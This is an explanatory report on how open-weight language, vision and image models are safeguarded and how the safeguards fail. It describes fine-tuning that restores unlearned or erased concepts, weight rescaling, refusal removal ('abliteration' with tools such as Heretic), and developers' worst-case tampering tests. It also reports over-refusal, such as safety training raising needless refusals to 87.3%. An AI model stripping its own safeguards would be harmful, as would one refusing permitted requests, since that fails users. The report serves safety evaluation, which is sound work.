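Language models contain pairs of matrices that work in a similar way. If someone multiplies one matrix by a number and divides the other by it, the model's answers stay the same but its response to training changes. Rosati and colleagues did this to the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. They then trained each version on 1,172 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio and tested it on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median.

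| Model | Correct on training questions | Correct on new questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After rescaling, the unfiltered model seemed more resistant to the attack than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the biology and rescaling had not changed its answers before the attack. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Rescaling isn't a useful safeguard either, because an attacker could reverse it just as easily.

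Rosati and colleagues go further in their introduction, calling the original resistance an artefact of how the weights were arranged. Their experiment doesn't establish that. Each run trained on quiz questions for 293 steps, while the original test used hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific text over 10,000 steps. They used plain gradient descent, and note that rescaling may have different effects with other training methods. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, although with only 100 questions and three runs, that gap could be due to chance.

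The finding that filtered models know less when they are released still holds, and Rosati and colleagues agree that filtering can be useful. But a developer can no longer treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum, because that figure comes from testing one kind of attack on one arrangement of the weights. Repeating the full 10,000-step test on the rescaled models would show how much resistance remains.

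### Training a model to resist retraining

Filtering training data cannot help with a model that has already been trained. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model withstand later attacks, and unlearning is meant to remove something it has already learned.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, classify 15 such defences by their intended effect on the attacker. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to ruin its general abilities in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

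Many of these defences rehearse an attack during training. If θ stands for the model's weights, the software simulates some harmful fine-tuning to get altered weights θ′, then adjusts θ to reduce

L(θ) + λR(θ′).

L is small when the released model is safe and useful, R is small when the attacked model behaves as the developer wants, and λ sets how much R matters. The weakness is that the developer has to choose the length of the rehearsed attack before release, and the attacker can then train for longer.

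Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four text-only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each protected model on three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, in separate runs at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after training than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the final harmfulness scores of all six protected versions were within 0.013 of the unprotected version's.

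The number 72 makes the defences look more uniformly bad than they were, because any increase in harmfulness counted, however small. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on the model Zephyr 7B. In some other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which is what a self-destructing defence is supposed to achieve.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a newer method that trains models against much longer simulated attacks. It saves computing by using the result of each simulated attack for several rounds of defence. The paper reports that PATCHER works against full fine-tuning, which had defeated earlier methods. Zloczower and colleagues did not test PATCHER, but their objection still applies in principle, since an attacker can train for longer than even a long simulated attack.

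Unlearning has similar problems. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal vectors when it processes harmful text. This is the safeguard that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon disabled. Rosati and colleagues made a very small language model unlearn the difference between two categories of news story. The model relearned it in 280 steps, or in 25 after they rescaled its weights. They made that comparison only once.

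Models that resist fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to other changes. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that protected text models gave many more harmful answers after changes to their prompts or internal vectors, even without retraining.

### Filtering the pictures an image generator learns from

Protecting an image generator through its weights means making it unable to draw certain things. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2 by training it without pictures that a detector had rated very likely to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable. Researchers later found that the models could still produce sexually explicit images.

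Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested child-safety organisations' recommendation that developers remove all pictures of children from any training data that also contains adult sexual content. The organisations recommend this because a generator can combine things that appear only separately in its training data, so removing known abuse images is not enough.

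The team first tested more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best one found 94% of the pictures that showed children. If a collection of a billion pictures had 50 million that showed children, that detector would miss 3 million of them.

For legal and ethical reasons, the team tested filtering with a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered pictures, and people judged the results. Filtering made the substitute harder to produce, but at most 12 prompts were enough to get one with high probability. The people in the filtered generators' pictures also looked at least six years older than those in the unfiltered generators' pictures.

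Further training on pictures of children removed almost all of this protection, and could restore the concept even when the original filtering had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give closed models limited protection and open models none. Filtering also made the generators worse at drawing related things, such as playgrounds.

This result is much worse than the one for biology, perhaps because the data differ. Restoring missing biology knowledge takes a large amount of specialised text, but ordinary photographs of common subjects are easy to find. A generator can also learn what something looks like from far fewer examples than a language model needs to learn a science. Filtering is therefore least promising against the misuse of open models that has already done the most visible harm.

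### Erasing a concept from a finished generator

Concept erasure takes less computation than training a new generator because it alters an existing one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the main methods. One of the best known, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), retrains the generator so that the noise it predicts for a prompt about the unwanted concept matches the noise it predicts for something else. Another method merges the concept into a broader category, so that a request for a particular painter's style might produce an ordinary painting.

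Later experiments recovered concepts erased with ESD, which the survey describes as irrecoverable. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested ESD and another leading method, Unified Concept Editing, and found that a little fine-tuning brought erased objects back in convincing detail. The erasure had mostly broken the link between the prompt and the picture and left much of the model's ability to draw the object intact.

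*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found that fine-tuning a generator on apparently unrelated pictures could also bring back a concept its developer had erased. A person who adapts a generator for harmless work could therefore undo the protection without knowing it was there.

How easily an erased concept returns depends on the concept and the erasure method. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), one version of the erasure method ESD stopped an image generator from producing golf balls, but fine-tuning on 50 pictures restored them. Restoring an artistic style took more pictures. The paper's explanation is that a style is spread over more of the network, so more weights have to change.

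The most recent comparison, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, then trained each altered generator for 100 steps, with one picture per step, to restore the style. A detector measured the share of generated pictures that still lacked the style. This share fell only from 92% to 72.5% with AdvUnlearn, but from 99% to zero with CeFlune. With the other four methods, including ESD, it ended between 1.5% and 18.5%.

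AdvUnlearn's result is encouraging, but 100 steps is a very short attack. Defences for language models often looked good at first and failed when training continued, so the same generator needs a much longer test. Erasing one painter's style from one old generator is also little evidence of how well the method would work on sexual images, which are a more important use for erasure.

### Retraining a vision-language model to be safer

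Repairs have worked better than lasting safeguards, at least on models whose users want the repairs to work. VLGuard (Zong et al., 2024) was an early dataset of images and text for making vision-language models safer. It contains about 2,000 unsafe examples and 1,000 harmless ones. Most of the unsafe examples teach the model to give a short refusal that begins with an apology.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this training in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, revised in February 2026. Before training, Qwen2-VL 7B gave harmful answers to 58.5% of a set of harmful requests written inside pictures, and afterwards to none. But its score on a general test with several pictures per question fell from 62.9 to 45.8.

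The model had also begun to refuse harmless instructions more often when they came with a picture. In tests by Ding and colleagues, it refused 17.6% of them as text alone and 42.2% with a plain white picture attached. Zhang and colleagues later found a similar reaction to blank pictures in models as their developers had released them, so this kind of safety training may be one of its causes.

Ding and colleagues tried two improvements. They first kept VLGuard's unsafe examples but replaced the short refusals with answers that explained the danger. They then built a new collection, MIS, with 4,000 examples of two pictures each. The danger often comes from the combination, as when a picture of a camera and one of a bedroom together suggest secret filming. Another AI model wrote the answers by describing both pictures, working out the possible danger and responding safely. The team added 500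 ordinary questions to preserve the trained model's general abilities.

The table gives the results for InternVL2.5 8B. The figures for dangerous and safe situations come from a test in which the same harmless-sounding request is safe with one picture and dangerous with another. A model that always helps will therefore do well in the safe situations and badly in the dangerous ones.

| Training | Harmful answers to text in pictures | Correct in dangerous situations | Correct in safe situations | General ability (MMStar) |
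|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 3.0% | 99.7% | 62.9 |
| Text-only safety examples | 30.6% | 1.0% | 99.3% | 60.5 |
| VLGuard, short refusals | 0% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 61.7 |
| VLGuard, reasoned answers | 0.6% | 35.4% | 88.3% | 62.0 |
| MIS | 0.6% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 63.1 |

Ding and colleagues say that MIS improves safety without any loss of general ability, and on their general tests the average score over five benchmarks rose from 60.5 to 61.3. But the model did worse in safe situations, and on a separate set of harmless requests it needlessly refused 20.3%, up from 5.7%. The older method, VLGuard, raised that rate to 87.3%, so MIS is still a large improvement.

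The methods differ largely in how readily they make the model object. With short refusals, VLGuard made InternVL handle 60.3% of dangerous situations correctly but fail in 36.7% of safe ones, a difference of 23.7 points. With reasoned answers, the difference was 23.8 points, and with MIS it was 27.7. By this rough measure, MIS made the model only slightly better at telling dangerous situations from safe ones. Its main advantage over the original VLGuard is that the model objects less often in safe situations.

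MIS did much better on its own test questions, cutting InternVL's rate of harmful answers from 80.1% to 0.2% on the easier set and from 84.5% to 0.2% on the harder one. The team made those questions in much the same way as the training examples, so these results are probably a best case. But the safer behaviour did extend to privacy and self-harm when the team left those subjects out of the training data.

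The same tests also found the fault in closed models. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 46.2% of the easier questions and 65.3% of the harder ones. Outsiders could discover this through the hosted service, but they could not retrain the version that everyone uses. The team could train safer versions of four open models themselves.

### Steering only the harmful requests

Steering, which leaves the weights unchanged, is another possible repair. Gulati and Raval's version only partly worked and needed a copy of the original model. NullSteer, a method from *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model to be repaired.

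Simple steering adds the same "refusal" vector to every request, which can make the model refuse harmless ones. NullSteer tries to avoid this by finding the directions that harmless requests don't use. It replaces each internal vector h with

h′ = h + λMPh.

The matrix P keeps only the part of h in the unused directions, M turns that part into a push towards refusal, and λ sets the strength of the push. If h comes from a harmless request, Ph should be zero, so nothing changes.

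Suppose a vector has three numbers, and the third is always zero for harmless requests. P then keeps only the third number. A harmless vector such as (2, 1, 0) is unaffected, while (2, 1, 3) is pushed towards a refusal.

Zhu and colleagues tested the NullSteer defence on three open vision-language models, using pictures altered to make the models comply with harmful requests. With no limit on the alterations, Qwen2-VL 7B complied 76.4% of the time without the defence and 13.3% with it. ASTRA, an earlier steering method, had already reduced the rate to 15.5%, so the improvement over existing work was small.

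An attacker who knows about the defence can design pictures to get around it. NullSteer gave partial protection against one such attack on an older model, MiniGPT-4, reducing the success rate from 49.1% to 19.3%.

NullSteer had little effect on ordinary use. Qwen2-VL's score on a general test of pictures and text went from 49.1 to 49.0, and the time to produce each token rose by less than 1%. Its score on XSTest, a set of safe instructions that models sometimes refuse, rose from 73.6 to 74.5. But XSTest uses only text, and VLGuard's side effects were much worse with pictures than with text, so NullSteer also needs to be tested on harmless requests with ordinary photographs.

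The mathematical guarantee is also limited to the directions in the harmless examples from which P is calculated. Zhu and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about eight harmless vectors, but eight vectors can cover at most eight directions out of thousands. The evidence that NullSteer doesn't affect other harmless requests comes from the test scores.

NullSteer does not protect against tampering, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the extra calculation, just as they can leave out a filter. It suits a company or hospital that wants its own copy to behave better.

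### Who could carry out these repairs

Only someone who trains a model from the start can filter its pre-training data. The filtering itself costs little, but applying it to an existing model requires repeating all of pre-training. In practice, only the original developer or a very well-funded outsider can choose to do this.

Ding and colleagues ran their experiments on eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which many university groups and small companies could rent. The training set has only 4,500 examples. Open models produced its pictures and answers, and people and GPT-4o checked the examples, but anyone who reuses the set avoids most of this work. The team adjusted all the weights in the language part of the model. LoRA would need less memory, but they did not report whether it would work as well.

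NullSteer needs no retraining and only a small set of examples. Someone who can already run a 7-billion-parameter model and read its internal vectors could probably set it up on the same machine, with some extra memory for making the altered pictures. This takes more technical skill than running a chatbot, but one person could do it and share the result.

These requirements are for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Inkling needs eight B300 processors just to run at full precision, and retraining all its weights would take several times as much memory. An outsider could still try steering or LoRA on a rented cluster, but neither Ding and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested their repairs on a model close to Inkling's size.

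A repaired model can also lose its safety training. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals that Meta and OpenAI had trained into their own models, and there is no obvious reason to expect an outsider's repair to last longer. Anyone who adapts a repaired model for another purpose should repeat the safety tests afterwards, with pictures as well as text.

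## Developers' tests before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model and still decide to keep it closed. Many developers test only the version they plan to ship, by sending it dangerous requests and counting how often it refuses. This test suits a hosted model, which customers will use in the form tested, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights can remove the safeguard that the test measures.

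In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report tests of the company's text-only model gpt-oss. One biology test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20% on it. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released in August 2025 scored about zero because it refused to answer. A copy that the team had retrained to answer and to be better at biology scored higher than the experts.

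A worst-case test measures what a model can do after someone removes its refusals and trains it further for a harmful purpose. The developer has to act as the attacker, so the result depends on how hard the developer tries.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had machine-learning skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger of the two gpt-oss models for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities.

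The developers then tried to make the model more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and answer expert questions, including questions about errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they used 264 practice puzzles in which the model had to break into a program or decode a message to find hidden text.

The team used o3, a closed OpenAI model, as its main comparison. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

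In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but most of its leads were small.

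In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped, and the gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up too early.

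Repeated attempts could make up for some of that weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

The comparison with other open models was uneven because the team retrained only gpt-oss. The other models would probably also have become more dangerous if retrained the same way, so the study may overstate how much danger gpt-oss added beyond what was already available. That errs on the side of caution, but the team did not measure how dangerous the existing open models could become, which is needed to estimate total risk.

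The team also tested whether reducing the biology in the training data had made gpt-oss less capable in biology. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. The two models did about equally well on biology once the team had removed their refusals, so halving the data seems to have had little effect. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered far more strictly, produced models with much less knowledge of biology.

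### From the results to the release

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

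That second conclusion depended partly on timing. When SecureBio made its assessment, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model available, and the retrained gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out before OpenAI had finished, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the retrained model. These releases from other companies had raised the baseline. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level.

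OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. For example, it added a test based on laboratory procedures that could not be found online. OpenAI turned down a request to give the models stronger supporting software in all the tests, saying it expected little further gain. OpenAI decided which recommendations to act on and whether to release the model.

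The conclusion also doesn't carry over to multimodal models. The model card notes that gpt-oss, which reads only text, is of limited use for laboratory work that depends on seeing. A model with the same knowledge and good vision could look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. A worst-case test of such a model needs to include pictures.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

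Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test for the multimodal models Inkling and Inkling-Small: the company's own evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and tests of copies retrained to stop refusing.

The company's evaluations covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, the ability to apply that knowledge, and a wide range of other misuse. One set paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. For example, a pair might use the same photograph of a door lock, once with a request to help a locked-out owner and once with a request to help a burglar.

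If the set covers every combination of 17 languages and three kinds of input, it has 51 conditions, and an average could hide a serious weakness in one of them. For example, a model that fails 2% of the time in 50 conditions and 50% of the time in the last, perhaps spoken requests in one language, would have an average failure rate of only 2.9%.

Thinking Machines reports that Inkling's results were in line with other open-weight models' but gives no scores for this set, so outsiders can't tell whether Inkling refuses spoken requests as reliably as written ones, or whether it is weaker in some languages. The company also doesn't say whether any audio prompts were dangerous because of the speaker's voice rather than the words. Wang and colleagues found that other models usually missed that kind of danger.

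The four outside organisations had access to the model before release and tested it for different risks. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how the model responded to vulnerable users in conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for misalignment, such as scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could detect when it was being tested.

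Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. It also reports that, in tests of safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. This comparison offers little reassurance if the other models' safeguards are weak. The company's summary of the testers' work includes no figures.

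For the third kind of test, the company fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and hacking evaluations on them. The copies gave no new help with these tasks and performed about as well as existing open models.

This test seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing refusals, but not training the copies to be better at biology or hacking. The gap may not be large, since Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their gains in biology to removing refusals and using a browser. But a skilled attacker could do more than the company did. The company also doesn't describe testing the altered copies with pictures or recordings, so there is little public evidence about how Inkling's ability to process them affects its worst-case risk.

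Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Its argument that other downloadable models were at least as capable in the dangerous areas is stronger than its argument from Inkling's refusals, which the company accepts are not a lasting safeguard.

### Scores on harmful and harmless prompts

Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges in Inkling's model card that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests that users present as role-play or phrase indirectly. The company adds that any open-weight model would have the same problem. That may be true, but its own figures suggest that the problem is much worse in some open models than in others.

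The figures come from FORTRESS, a benchmark with adversarial prompts, which ask for harmful help, and benign ones. Higher scores are better on both. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the adversarial prompts and 0% on the benign ones, and a model that answered everything would do the reverse. The sum of the two scores minus 100 is zero in both cases, so it roughly measures how well a model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. The table combines scores from Inkling's card and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

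| Model | Access | Adversarial | Benign | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | open-weight | 78.0% | 95.9% | 73.9 |
| Inkling-Small | open-weight | 71.6% | 96.9% | 68.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | open-weight | 86.3% | 90.1% | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | open-weight | 77.3% | 95.4% | 72.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 65.6% | 97.2% | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 36.0% | 98.5% | 34.5 |
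| Claude Fable 5 | hosted | 96.0% | 55.1% | 51.1 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | hosted | 82.4% | 98.1% | 80.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | hosted | 91.3% | 94.1% | 85.4 |

Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate on adversarial prompts, about 4% compared with 22% for Inkling. But it also failed on almost 45% of harmless prompts, compared with about 4% for Inkling. Given 100 prompts of each kind, Claude would give 18 fewer harmful answers than Inkling but needlessly refuse about 41 more harmless requests. That trade-off might be good for questions about biological weapons and poor for a homework helper.

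A model can do well on both the adversarial and the harmless sets, as Claude 4.5 Haiku did. DeepSeek V4 Pro did well only on the harmless set. A model's ranking also depends on which models it is compared with. Inkling has the best adversarial score of the open models on its own card, but MiniMax M2.7, which appears only on the later card for Inkling-Small, did better.

Most of these differences disappear on StrongREJECT, an easier benchmark of harmful requests. Every model on the two cards scored between 97.4% and 99.8%. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 98.6%, although their adversarial scores on FORTRESS were 42 points apart. A developer that published only StrongREJECT scores could make a model with weak refusals look as safe as any other.

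Even the FORTRESS scores measure only the models as shipped. They help a company choose a model for its customers, but they don't show what someone could do with an altered copy. The cards also have no matching scores for harmful images or recordings.

### How many developers test altered copies

Few developers have reported worst-case tests. Casper and colleagues read the technical report or model card for the most popular model from each of ten organisations. These organisations had the most downloaded models on Hugging Face by October 2025, among those that had released a language or multimodal model that year. Only OpenAI's report, on gpt-oss, mentioned testing the model after tampering. Those without such tests included the reports for Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3.

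The researchers also checked six image and video generators often used to make deepfakes, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Wan. None of the developers reported tampering tests, and only those of FLUX and Wan reported choosing training data with safety in mind. Casper and colleagues stress that developers may run tests they don't report. Still, these generators have the clearest record of harm among open models, and their developers have published the least about how easily people can alter them.

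The survey covers models up to October 2025, so it doesn't include Inkling. Later reports by other large companies still leave out tests of tampering. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) assesses an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes and analyses computer code. Meta excluded malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It intends to include such tests in future.

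Meta's assumption doesn't justify the omission, because one expert can retrain a model and publish it for people with no expertise to download. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Meta also found that some models described in general terms how to solve a hacking puzzle instead of solving it, possibly because of their safety training. A retrained copy might not stop at a general description.

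Meta's tests also excluded multimodal tasks, which matters less for a model that works with code. Meta compared the model with three other open models, found its abilities similar or lower, and rated the risk as "moderate", which allowed the release under Meta's own framework.

Small tests make it easy to find "no clear difference" between models. Meta's model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking puzzles, and gpt-oss solved 11. If the puzzles are a random sample of similar tasks, a score of 10 out of 40 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so a model with a real advantage of ten points could easily look no better than its rivals. On another test, none of the four models took over any of ten practice machines, so the success rate could not distinguish them. When a developer treats "no clear difference" as a reason to release, a less precise test makes release more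 likely.

Google DeepMind published its report on Gemma 4 in July 2026. The company tested the models without filters, which is the right choice for an open release, and found "minimal policy violations" with text and image inputs at every size. It also reported major improvements over earlier Gemma models, with few unjustified refusals. The report gives no figures for these findings and describes no tests of altered copies. Its safety results mention only text and images, although three of the five models also accept audio.

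### Checks by people outside the company

Outsiders have partly confirmed Google's claim of improvement. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used software that searches for many different prompts that make a model misbehave. These attacks succeeded about 19% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. The paper suggests that adding vision to Gemma 3 may have disrupted what the model had learned about handling text safely. This is only a guess, and Gemma 4, which also has vision, did better.

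Gemma 4 did much worse on misinformation, where 52.8% of attacks succeeded. This is consistent with Google's claim of "minimal policy violations", because the five kinds of harmful content listed in its safety policies don't include misinformation. Developers choose the rules as well as the tests, and a model can follow the rules closely while failing on a harm the rules don't cover.

The same study shows that developers need fresh attacks for each model, because reusing old ones can make a new model look much safer than it is. Prompts that the software found by attacking Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, about a fifth of the rate for prompts aimed at Gemma 4 itself.

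Governments can also test a model before its weights are released. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which takes in images as well as text, but their tests covered only hacking. Their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), first appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a service and four days before the deadline it had set for releasing the weights.

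Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its true success rate is uncertain because a model that succeeds 20% of the time would still have at most one success in ten attempts about 38% of the time. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

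The comparison with open models matters more for the decision to release. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills in June, reached step 11 on average. On a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by finding that their models did not go significantly beyond existing open ones. On these preliminary results, Kimi K3 would have had trouble meeting that standard in hacking.

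The institutes tested Kimi K3 as Moonshot provided it, without retraining. Because the model didn't refuse the hacking tasks, removing refusals would probably have added little, as with gpt-oss, but further training in hacking might have added more. A fuller assessment would have needed the weights and more time than the four days between publication and the deadline.

OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Meta and Google each chose the tests for its own model, judged the results and decided whether to release it, and each had reasons to want it released. OpenAI published enough detail for others to criticise its method, and it disclosed the urgent recommendations it rejected. Thinking Machines used more outside testers and covered images and sound, but published mostly conclusions. It acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify wider access or what should stop a release, and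 it promises a more detailed framework. If it set those criteria before testing its next model and let its outside testers publish their own results, readers could rely less on its own claims.

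## What counts of downloads, altered copies and abuse show

Developers' tests estimate what people could do with a model after its release. The field data on what people have actually done are counts of the altered copies they publish, the downloads those copies get and the abusive material that investigators find. These counts are partial because nobody can observe what a person does with a model on a private computer.

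### Altered copies of text models

In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models, whose weights someone had edited to stop them refusing requests. By May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR on WXXI News. Part of this growth probably comes from free programs such as Heretic, which can make these edits in a few minutes with two typed commands.

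Two later counts used other definitions. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. In late September, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, counted more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories (folders of model files) whose publishers advertised the models as uncensored or free of safeguards (CBS News, *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*).

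The number of altered models almost certainly didn't quadruple between July and September. The July count covers three tags, while the September count covers anything that people advertised in a similar way. Only the figures for 2024 and May 2026 seem to count the same thing, and even they depend on what people choose to call their models. None of the counts include models that people altered without saying so. Labels can also be exaggerated. For example, the creator of one abliterated version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

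The counts also don't reflect differences between models. An altered copy of a weak model from 2024 counts the same as an altered copy of GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts when Anthropic tested it. None of the published totals separates models that accept images from text-only models.

The average delay between a model's release and the appearance of altered copies has fallen from more than 24 days in 2024 to less than three now, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language summary of a WIRED article on Tech Against Terrorism's work. A developer who finds a serious problem a week after releasing a popular model will probably be too late to keep an unguarded version off the internet.

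### Repositories, downloads and users

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which reprints the article, doesn't mention any independent check of these numbers. They average about 3,700 downloads per model, but they don't show how many people have one of these models.

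One altered model can appear in several repositories, because people often publish compressed versions for smaller computers. One person can download the same files several times, and a program that fetches a model every time it starts can add thousands of downloads without adding a user. If such programs made 5 million of the 13 million downloads, the other 8 million could have come from one million users downloading eight times each or four million downloading twice each.

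Download counts can also understate use. In September 2026, the company Abliteration.ai began selling access to altered models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web page and an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Such a service needs to download a model only once, however many customers it has. The count of altered models also leaves out those that people make at home with Heretic and don't share.

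The number of repositories doesn't reliably show how many copies are in use. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had marketed for offensive hacking. The removal reduced the number of repositories by one, but anyone who had already downloaded the model still had it.

Another common figure is a program's number of "stars" on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Alice, a company that sells AI safety testing, reports that Heretic has 17,800. A star works much like a bookmark, so the count measures interest rather than use.

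### What the altered copies will answer

The Financial Times and Alice tested some altered models. The newspaper used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3, a text-only model from Meta, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to requests about chemical weapons, card theft and child abuse. Most versions of Gemma 3 can process images, but the article describes only written requests.

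These tests show how easy the alteration is, but not how often altered copies answer accurately, because the article gives examples and no rates. Google replied that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own models before release.

In a pilot study published on 1 July in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and about a third of their answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot used only single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 terrorist uses of AI on the group's list.

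The second round, in October, was larger. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the group tested 162 models and ranked 134. Each model got 627 prompts, made up of more than 200 requests in three versions each. The user claimed to be a terrorist in one version, presented the request as part of a covert operation in another, and claimed to be a safety researcher in the third.

The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 of the 134 models tested failed, another 51 gave some useful advice, and two, both Anthropic's, passed provisionally. A model failed if it gave one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently.

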